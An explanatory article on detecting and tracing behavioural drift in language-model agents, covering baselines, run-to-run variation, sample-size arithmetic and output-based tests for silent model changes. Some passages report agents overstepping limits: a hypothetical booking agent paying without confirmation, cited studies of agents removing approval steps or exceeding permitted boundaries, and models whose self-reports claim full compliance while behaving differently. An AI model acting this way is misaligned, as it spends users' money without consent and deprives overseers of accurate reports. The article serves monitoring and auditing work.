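# Detecting, explaining and tracing behavioural drift in language-model agents

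## What behavioural drift is and the four questions asked about it

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an AI agent tends to act on the same inputs, larger than its ordinary variation between runs. An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and software that let it work through a task in steps. It reads a request, takes an action such as a search or a payment, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Companies that deploy agents often rent the model from a provider, who can change it without telling them, and they keep editing the other parts themselves. An agent may therefore behave differently within a few months, and the people who rely on it may not have been told that anything changed.

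The study of drift is older than language models. Engineers who monitor sensors and production lines use the term concept drift for a change in the distribution that generates their data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) separates the tasks of establishing whether and when a change happened, measuring its severity, locating the part of the data it affects, and describing it so that a human operator can act. People investigating drift in agents face the same tasks, but they must also consider that any of an agent's many replaceable parts could be responsible.

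### The parts of an agent, and how each can change

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training on text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers often then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore how the model tends to behave.

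Engineers use the term "harness" for everything around the model, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions and a permission model, which is the set of rules for which actions run automatically and which need the user's approval.

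A model's public name determines very little of this. According to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Even when the weights stay fixed, the serving software can change a model's output. A host may quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or route some requests to a different model. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision at which it serves each model. Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial endpoints monitored hourly for more than four months. Of these changes, 34 were on models with openly published weights, where users might have expected stability.

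Changes to the harness can also alter behaviour without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced user complaints to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief in the system prompt (the standing text the model receives before every request). *ProbeID* (2026) found remote tools whose behaviour had changed even though the version number users had pinned stayed the same. Memory can also change an agent's behaviour without an engineer's involvement. In the design that *Memento-Skills* (2026) proposes, the weights stay fixed after training, and the agent's behaviour changes only because it writes new skills to a store and later reads them back.

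The effect of changing a harness depends on what one measures. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed model inside 35 successive releases of a coding harness, on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. They observe that users who notice such regressions usually blame the model. The effect on a safety measure can be far larger. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI's models became over a hundred times less prone to compromise systems outside a test's scope once OpenAI ran them with its production harness and system prompt. That figure comes from the developer and covers a single evaluation.

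### Drift between versions, drift within a run, and two lookalikes

A configuration is one fixed combination of model, sampling settings, instructions, tools and memory. Drift between versions is a difference between two configurations of the same agent on different dates. To find it, an investigator compares the later agent's behaviour with a baseline, which is the recorded behaviour of a reference configuration.

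An agent can drift within a single run, without a change of version. As a session lengthens, the original instructions make up a smaller share of the transcript the model works from. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which agents drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) found shifts in tone and self-description across 23 models placed in long coding sessions, though the models were continuing transcripts that other systems had produced. Starting a fresh session clears the transcript but not what the agent wrote to persistent memory, so drift that began in one run can carry over into the next.

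Anyone who compares single runs can mistake random variation for drift. The software running a model usually samples tokens according to their probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) account for this by running an unchanged configuration twice in separate sessions. They count a difference between models as drift only if it is larger than the difference between those two runs.

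A changed mix of requests is harder to spot, because it can move an average a long way and no amount of extra data makes it go away. Suppose an agent sometimes asks customers to confirm before it pays. Write p(x) for the probability that it asks on requests of type x, and q(x) for the share of requests that are of that type. The rate that shows up in the logs is

r = Σ q(x) · p(x), summed over all types x.

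An agent might always ask before buying a flight but only half the time before buying a train ticket. If flights fall from 80% to 20% of these requests, the rate of asking in the logs drops from 90% to 60%, even though the agent has not changed. Hinder and colleagues call a change in q, the mix of requests, virtual drift, and a change in p, how the agent responds to a given request, real drift. Only real drift is behavioural drift. The two can also cancel out, so a steady rate in the logs is weak evidence that the agent is stable. The remedy is to give both versions of the agent the same test questions, which are fixed prompts that each measure one tendency.

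### Four questions about a booking agent

A hypothetical travel company runs an agent that searches for trips and pays with the customer's stored card. In March the agent asked for confirmation before paying. In June it often pays without asking, although the company still calls the model by the same name.

| Question | Put to the booking agent | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | On the same requests, does it ask less often in June than in March? | Yes, by more than its run-to-run variation |
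| Explanation | What is different about its conduct? | It skips the question for returning customers |
| Source tracing | Which training data, prompt, tool or record caused the difference? | The customer memory that the company switched on in May |
| Fact-level | Which single statement is involved? | A stored record: "Customer dislikes being asked twice" |

The single statement does not have to be in memory. For example, the model might have lost the knowledge that a certain fare is non-refundable, and so have begun to treat a payment as easy to reverse.

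These four questions are separate, and answering one does not answer the next. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames detection as a test of the hypothesis that a model's parameters are the same at two dates. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that something changed but not what, which could be how the model handles payments or how it spells Portuguese place names. The provider may not explain the change either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that two companies, when asked about suspected changes, replied that they could not share details.

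A negative result is just as limited, since it holds only for the behaviour tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports exploratory evidence that tests aimed at particular risks catch regressions that overall scores miss. Asking the agent about its own habits is a poor test. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same persona and memory and ran 5,760 trials. All three models' self-reports indicated full compliance with company policy, yet some pairs of models behaved significantly differently under pressure. The booking agent's self-report in June might likewise be that it always confirms, even if it no longer does.

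A good description of the new conduct does not establish its cause. The agent skips the question for returning customers, which suggests that memory is responsible, but a prompt line about not repeating questions could produce the same pattern, as could fine-tuning on conversations with impatient regulars. It is also possible that in March a permission rule in the harness blocked every payment until the customer approved it, and that someone has since relaxed the rule for known customers. The agent's conduct would then have changed without any change in the model's inclinations. Gertler and colleagues distinguish instructions, which are text that the model may or may not follow, from permissions, which are enforced by software outside the model.

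Causes also accumulate over time. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) edited an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original text. A second model scored how strongly the agent showed the new style. The score was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 after the edit and the accumulated memories, and 5.4 after the original text was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points) remained. The experiment used only five tasks and one model family, but it illustrates how an investigator can correctly identify the prompt edit that started a change and still not fully undo the change by reverting the edit.

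Finally, tracing drift to the memory store does not identify which record caused it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models sets of five or six personal anecdotes about a user, such as one who hates waiting, followed by unrelated professional tasks. The models moved important tool settings to worse values at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral anecdotes. One category of worse value was the removal of approval steps. The researchers tuned their scenarios to provoke the effect, so these rates do not show how often it occurs in everyday use. This comparison attributes the change to the set of anecdotes as a whole. Isolating the effect of one record means neutralising it and replaying the rest of the run. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates that this takes up to one extra run per retrieved record at every action,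 so a run with ten records retrieved at each of twenty actions could need up to 200 replays.

The inference also fails in the other direction. An engineer who opens the memory store and sees "Customer dislikes being asked twice" has found a possible cause, but the record may already have been there in March, when the agent was still asking.

### What an investigator can see

Which questions are answerable depends on access, and there are three levels of access to a model:

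- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs.
- Grey-box access adds token probabilities. If the chance that the booking agent's next token begins a confirmation question falls from 98% to 80%, most individual runs look as they did before, and the probabilities reveal the shift at once.
- White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can search activations for patterns that accompany a trait, such as haste, before the trait shows in any output.

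Published definitions of grey-box access, the middle level, differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts access to some activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for an investigator who has deployment logs, prompts and tool records but not the weights.

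Those records need separate treatment because having them depends little on having access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes training data, source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access. For drift, the useful records are old checkpoints (saved copies of earlier weights), training data, past prompts, records of tool calls, and a log of what entered memory and when. The travel company probably has the last three but no weights, so it could trace the missing confirmations to a memory record but not to a training example. The model's provider is in roughly the opposite position. A regulator may have only transcripts to start with.

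Old checkpoints matter most when nobody recorded a baseline, since without either there is no March agent to compare with. Customers of hosted models depend on the provider for access to old checkpoints. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine providers document a way to pin a fixed version, and that providers retire versions on their own schedules. Sometimes a retired model remains available elsewhere. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API. But another host may add its own filters or precision settings, so its copy may behave differently from the original.

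Investigators must also assess the outputs, which can run to thousands of transcripts. They commonly use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores or labels the first one's answers. Kang and colleagues note that judges have known biases, including sensitivity to the length of an answer and the order of the options. A hosted judge can also change between March and June while keeping the same name, which would make an unchanged agent appear to drift. For the booking agent, it is better to check the log directly, since it either shows a confirmation before the payment or does not.

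### Other meanings of the word

Authors use "drift" for quantities that have little in common. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt, which an investigator has to rule out. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the rate at which agents overstep their permitted boundaries during a task. That rate barely varied across four repetitions, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model, so an agent could score badly on it without changing over time.

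Other papers use "drift" for a possible cause of changed behaviour. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies reworded tool descriptions and renamed parameters. In *DriftGuard*, "memory drift" means that a bad record diverts the agent's actions, while *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term for how far the stored text has moved from the truth, whether or not the agent acts on it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) computes its drift score by comparing the user's prompts with reference texts, so the score can rise when the user changes but the agent does not. *Agent Drift* (2026) does address the agent's conduct, and divides drift into semantic, coordination and behavioural types, but it derives these types from 342 projected cases, not observed ones.

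From here on, "drift" without a qualifier means a change in an agent's behaviour on the same inputs that exceeds run-to-run variation. An altered tool, prompt, memory or set of weights is only a candidate cause until someone shows that the agent's behaviour depends on it.

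## How much an unchanged agent varies

Before looking for drift, an investigator has to measure how much an unchanged agent varies from run to run. This variation can be large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web software, one agent attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports five runs for each of 432 combinations of task and agent settings, and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to run-to-run noise.

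### Why identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 programming tasks. Each configuration made ten passes through the whole set. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst pass of the same configuration.

They also compared the transcripts token by token and found that two runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, both runs produced the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". "Let me search" led to a search of a single file and a failed repair, while "Let me check" led to a wider search and a successful repair. Since the model continues from its own earlier words, an early difference in phrasing can change all its later actions.

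Runs can still differ when the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, is set to zero so that it always takes the most probable one. Rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests and divides the arithmetic, and they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction in spread at temperature zero. The setting also cut the success rate of one of their agents from 31.4% to 20.4%. A test at temperature zero may therefore measure an agent that behaves differently from the one customers use.

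### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, an investigator first freezes the configuration. For the booking agent, this means fixing the model version, sampling settings, system prompt, tools, permission rules and memory contents. Every run should start from the same copy of the memory; otherwise, early runs change what later ones read.

The next step is to choose tasks, and a few tasks usually account for most of the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 test items. The agent passed 15 items every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Items with mixed results are sensitive to small shifts in the agent's tendencies but need many repeats. Items that always pass need few repeats, and a failure on one is strong evidence of change. Keeping only the items that passed in a handful of baseline runs is a mistake, though,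 because some passed by luck and will look worse next time even if the agent hasn't changed.

The same judge should score every run. Since a hosted judge can change too, the safest course is to keep the raw March transcripts and have one judge score both sets together. Before trusting the scores, the investigator should also check that the test can detect a failure. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) removed the agent's memory to confirm that accuracy collapsed, then supplied the correct evidence to confirm that it recovered. Checks of this kind exposed four bugs, including one that reused cached responses across repeats, which makes an agent look far steadier than it is.

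Finally, the investigator logs what ran. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows what happens without such a log. Leong gave agents harmless office tasks, mainly to check that they did not avoid their memory tools, and also measured how often a security detector flagged these sessions. In one condition, where GPT-4o had to consult its memory and then share a document, the detector flagged 30.6% of 720 sessions in the first collection and 0.7% of 720 in the second.

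The fall came from a change in the agent's behaviour. It shared the document in 32.1% of sessions in the first collection and 0.7% in the second. In 715 of the later sessions, it consulted its memory and then stopped. Leong could not say whether the provider had changed the model, because neither collection recorded which model the provider served. Leong had also modified the test software between collections to capture more about each memory call, so that change is another possible cause.

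Leong's software now logs the model name returned with each response, the provider's system fingerprint (an identifier for the serving set-up), the sampling settings and the code version. Some of Leong's other experiments had recorded a code version, but all of those versions were marked as having uncommitted edits, so nobody could recover the exact code from them.

Logging cannot capture every change when someone else hosts the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed its agent versions and model names, but the hosting services chose which build to serve and did not disclose it. The variation it measured therefore includes the effects of any undisclosed changes during the runs. For the same reason, a baseline collected in one afternoon may understate normal variation, while one collected over several weeks may include a real change and treat it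 as normal. Dating the runs at least lets an investigator look for an abrupt shift in the results partway through.

### Seven identical runs of a finance agent

Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, followed most of this procedure with an agent they had neither built nor tuned. The agent comes with a public benchmark of financial research questions and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran it seven times on the same 18 questions, and a fixed judge scored the answers against 149 criteria. The runs passed 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 criteria.

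Runs with similar totals could still differ in which criteria the agent met. The totals for the third and fourth runs differed by only three criteria, yet 21 criteria flipped, meaning that the agent met them in one run and missed them in the other. Between 15 and 28 criteria flipped in each of the five consecutive pairs compared. The total cost differed by up to 17% between consecutive runs, and the cost of a single question ranged from 0.16 to 5.43 times its cost in the previous run.

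The researchers then used an automated system to look for improvements. In each round, it read the records of the agent's runs, diagnosed a failure, made one change and kept the change if a single new run on the 18 questions beat a threshold. They ran this search twice, once to reduce cost and once to raise accuracy. The cost search moved the reading of long documents to a cheaper model and added two instructions to the system prompt. The accuracy search added two paragraphs to the prompt, mostly about ambiguous financial terms. After these changes, the score rose from 109 to 130 criteria, a gain of 14 percentage points.

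Before any of this, the researchers had set aside nine questions about other companies. They wrote down how they would judge each result, then ran the original and changed agents three times each on those questions. To calculate a 95% interval, they repeated the following step 10,000 times: draw nine questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between the agents.

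| Aim of the search | Result on the 18 development questions | Result on the 9 held-out questions | 95% interval on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 0.33 times the original cost | 0.34 times the original cost | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Higher accuracy | +14 points | +1.5 points | −5.3 to +7.2 points |

The cost saving is convincing because the whole interval lies below 0.83, the lowest ratio the researchers had seen between two consecutive runs of the unchanged agent. Accuracy may not have improved.

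There are two likely reasons why the 14-point gain shrank. One is luck, since the starting run passed 109 criteria, the second-lowest of the seven totals, and 130 was the best score of the search. Measured from the seven-run average of about 115, the gain would have been 10 points. When the system kept the same two paragraphs and added a third, it scored 113 and then 117. The other reason is that the paragraphs addressed ambiguities in the development questions that the held-out questions may not share. The data cannot separate the two reasons, and nine questions are too few to rule out a modest real gain.

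### Null tests

A null test applies the full comparison to two samples from the same configuration. If the investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, about one null test in twenty should show a difference. A much higher rate means the method does not account for a source of variation.

Random variation can easily be mistaken for a real difference when each system has only one score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych, in which a standard significance test found differences between two identical systems in up to 26% of comparisons, rather than the nominal 5%. It also describes a configuration that scored 0.054 higher than another on a group of tasks because it scored 0.300 higher on one of them. When that task was rerun several times, both configurations scored 0.800 every time.

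Null comparisons also provide a baseline for real ones. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agent memory, ran each configuration four times. It counted the tasks gained and lost in all 16 pairings of a run with memory and a run without it, then made the same count between pairs of memoryless runs. Only gains and losses beyond the second count suggest that memory had an effect.

With few runs, a simple check is to shuffle the version labels and see how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every June run scored below every March run, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With four runs of each version, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

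### The smallest change a test can find

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error (SE), which describes how much the measured difference would vary if someone repeated the whole comparison.

If the agent has not changed, the measured difference falls within 1.96 SE of zero 95% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore reports drift when the difference is larger than 1.96 SE. Suppose the true change is exactly 1.96 SE. The measured difference then lands above the threshold only half the time, so the test misses the change as often as it finds it. To find it 80% of the time, the true change must lie a further 0.84 SE beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

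minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

For a behaviour that either happens or does not, with rates p₁ and p₂ and n independent runs per version,

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

Setting the change equal to 2.8 SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the booking agent asked for confirmation in 90% of cases in March, and the company wants to detect a fall to 80%. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more runs.

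| Confirmation rate in March | Confirmation rate in June | Independent runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 59 |
| 90% | 80% | about 196 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 88% | about 3,830 |

The same rule reproduces Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for coding agents. When the score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point change takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point change takes 36, with each run a full pass over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on one machine-learning task. They estimated that telling the pairings apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

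Comparing single runs of the finance agent can reliably detect only large drift. The seven totals have a standard deviation of about 6.4 criteria, so by this rule the minimum detectable drift between two runs is about 25 criteria, or 17 percentage points. The accuracy search, however, accepted changes on a gain of one point. Three runs per version would lower the minimum to about 10 points, although a standard deviation estimated from seven runs is rough.

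The size of the baseline limits how small a drift can be detected, however many runs are recorded later. Suppose the company recorded only 50 March runs and can no longer run the March agent. Even with unlimited June runs, the SE cannot fall below √(0.09/50), about 4.2 points, so the minimum detectable drift stays near 12 points. To detect a 10-point fall, a company has to record more than 50 baseline runs while it can still run the original agent.

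A small pilot can show how many runs are needed. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* used 12 pilot histories to estimate how many would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. The first estimate was 248, partly because one memory format preserved only 46% of the evidence the agent needed, which made scores unstable. After the format was repaired, the estimate fell to 48, so it can help to look for avoidable noise before adding runs.

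### Pairs, paraphrases and repeated looks

The figure of 196 applies when the March and June runs use unrelated requests. Giving both versions the same requests usually reduces it, because some requests almost always produce a confirmation and others seldom do, and comparing the versions on the same request cancels out that difference. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the June agent drops the confirmation on 12 and adds one on 2, a net fall of 10 percentage points. Only the requests whose outcome changed add to the uncertainty, and the variance per pair is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, compared with 0.25 for unrelated samples. The comparison therefore needs about 102 pairs instead of 196 runs per version. Pairing gives no reduction if the agent is as unpredictable on one repeated request as it is across different requests.

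Different wordings of the same request tend to produce the same outcome, so they are not independent observations. An agent that skips the confirmation for "Book me the 9:10 to Leeds" will probably skip it for "Get me on the 9:10 to Leeds" too. If each request has m wordings, and the outcomes for different wordings of the same request have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information about requests in general as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. For example, twenty requests in ten wordings each make 200 runs, which with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 54 independent runs.

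Leong found this problem in the study's own data. Across 36 nominally different scenarios, the agent received only six distinct pieces of stored content. In one cell, the measured rate was 95.5%, with a 95% interval of 93.6% to 96.9% when Leong treated every session as independent and 55.1% to 99.7% when Leong counted the six distinct contents instead. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, deal with the problem by calculating one result for each original task, including all its rewordings, and estimating uncertainty from the differences between tasks.

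Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a company compares fresh, independent samples every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Comparing each week with the same March baseline makes the errors correlated. If the March sample was unusually good, the alarm may go off week after week, and the repeated alarms will look like confirmation. Adding runs to one growing sample and stopping when the result becomes significant also raises the false-alarm rate, from a nominal 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks.

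The simplest protection is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% between them. With 12 looks, the booking agent then needs about 340 runs per version at each look, up from 196. An investigator who tests thousands of facts at once faces the same problem on a larger scale. Another safeguard is a stopping rule that does not depend on the result. In one experiment, Leong collected sessions until 30 had met an entry condition or the total reached 120, regardless of the behaviour being measured in those 30.

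### What "no change found" leaves open

A test can fail to find a change because the agent is stable or because the test was too small. Suppose the booking agent confirms in 90% of 196 March runs and 88% of 196 June runs. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The company may report that it found no significant drift, but it should add that the data are compatible with a fall of about 8 points.

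To claim that an agent has stayed the same, an investigator must set equivalence bounds beforehand, which are the limits within which a change would be too small to matter. If the whole interval estimated for the change lies within these bounds, the data support the claim. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) uses bounds of ±10 points and gives each comparison two labels. The first records whether the interval excludes zero, and the second whether it lies inside the bounds, beyond them or neither. A change can therefore be real but unimportant, and a comparison can be too imprecise to support any conclusion.

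The choice of bounds matters for the finance agent because the interval for its accuracy gain, −5.3 to +7.2 points, lies within ±10 but not ±5. The cheaper version's accuracy on the held-out questions was 3.7 points lower, with an interval from −8.9 to +1.1. Galeone and colleagues correctly describe this as within noise, but a buyer who cannot accept a loss of nine points does not yet have evidence that the cheaper version is good enough.

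Showing that an agent has stayed the same can take as many runs as finding a change. If the booking agent's true rate is 90% in both months, the company needs about 620 runs per version for an 80% chance of showing that the difference lies within ±5 points, using the standard equivalence test at the 5% level. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. An agent that confirms in all 60 runs may still skip the confirmation about 5% of the time, since the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n. A measured difference of zero does not prove equality either. Leong found no difference between two conditions but declined to call them equal, because the study had not set equivalence bounds in advance.

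### The same answer by different actions

These calculations all depend on what the investigator measures. An agent can give consistent final answers but vary in the steps it takes to reach them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases, and measured agreement on each case as the share of runs that matched the most common result.

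| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In an older case from the same study, an agent decided in each of three runs to escalate a data problem to a person. It checked past fixes before reference data in two runs and after it in the third, and it called the tool that hands the problem to a person in only one run. Someone who saw only the decisions would have thought the agent behaved identically each time.

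Some of these differences matter more than others. Among the older records, Khatchadourian found 122 cases in which the decision never varied but the sequence of tools did. In 17, only the order changed; in 58, the agent called the same tools a different number of times; and in 47, it used a different set of tools. For the booking agent, checking train times before flight times is probably harmless, but the company cares if the agent leaves out the confirmation. The strictest measure also counts differences that may not matter, such as a reworded explanation passed to a tool, so low agreement is a reason to check the transcripts but doesn't establish drift.

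Raj and colleagues offer a way to test whole sequences of actions. They separate composition, meaning which actions an agent takes and in what proportions, from ordering. For either one, they choose a measure of similarity between two runs and calculate

D = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

If the two groups come from the same distribution, D is zero on average, however variable the agent is. If June runs resemble each other more than they resemble March runs, D rises. The researchers designed the test to compare original prompts with altered ones, but the formula works equally well for comparing two dates. Their separate test of final outputs is less suitable for drift because it assumes perfect consistency, and most agents would already have failed it in March.

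Any comparison of actions also needs a complete log. Khatchadourian deleted all the recorded tool calls from 48 runs and recalculated the agreement scores. Agreement was still perfect, because the empty records all matched.

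## Detecting a change from outputs alone

A company that freezes its own prompts, tools and memory may still end up with a different agent if the provider changes the model. The company has to judge from the outputs alone whether the provider is still serving the model the company tested.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a hypothesis test. Suppose a company sends the same set of prompts to a model's API address in March and again in June. Let P be the distribution of answers in March and Q the distribution in June. The null hypothesis is P = Q, and the company rejects it if the March and June samples differ more than would be expected of two samples from the same model. An auditor can use the same test to check whether a host serves the model it advertises, by running the published weights privately and taking P from their answers.

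Earlier work compared benchmark scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had labelled these as separate versions, so the study measured a known change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that comparing benchmark scores takes thousands of queries. It also describes a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

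### Comparing samples of text

Model Equality Testing needs only text. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked each model to continue them for 50 tokens, about ten times per passage. The test then works as follows:

1. Take two continuations of the same passage and count the positions at which they have the same token. If each word were one token, "Your train leaves at nine" and "Your train departs at nine" would match at four positions.
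2. Average this count over pairs within the first sample, pairs within the second, and pairs that take one continuation from each.
3. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the between-sample average. The result is the distance between the samples, and it has the same form as the measure D that Raj and colleagues use for sequences of actions.
4. Shuffle the sample labels many times to see how large a distance arises by chance.

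Statisticians call the count in the first step a kernel and the distance a maximum mean discrepancy. The choice of kernel matters. A kernel that counts only identical continuations would detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long texts may contain no two that are identical.

However, counting position by position can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes, confirmed" half the time and "no, cancelled" the other half, while another model splits its answers evenly between "yes, cancelled" and "no, confirmed". Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the distance is zero even though they never give the same answer.

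In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions (a watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-made), but its power varied widely. It detected 8-bit quantization 79% of the time for Llama-3 8B but only 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. It was also weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The test could detect changes unrelated to its prompts. Using the Wikipedia passages, it detected a difference more than half the time after 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code.

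Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter outputs.

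This kind of audit needs an accurate reference. The standard Llama-3.1 prompt template inserts the current date, but the hosts' token counts implied that they left it out, so the researchers used an older template without it. With the standard template, they might have mistaken a formatting difference for a different model. They did not show any provider the results before publication, so no provider had a chance to explain a failure. Every endpoint at Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

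### One token and its probabilities

Some providers return the logarithms of token probabilities on request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses them to test a model for changes with the one-letter prompt "x" and a one-token reply.

The user sends the prompt repeatedly in two periods and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Rounding errors make these values wobble even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, and n tokens appear in all, the test statistic is

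S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

A token missing from one reply gets the lowest value in that reply, because its true value cannot be higher. Shuffling the replies between periods then shows how large S would be by chance.

The researchers built a benchmark of small changes by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise to five open models. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a changed model produces a larger statistic than a comparison of a model with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. The intervals for the first two overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the questions is price. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the questions.

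All three methods performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. They had no record of true changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, and they flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of which were among the 19 at OpenAI. The strict threshold probably missed some smaller changes, though the number is unknown.

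The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which ruled out one-token requests.

### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. The researchers call these prompts border inputs.

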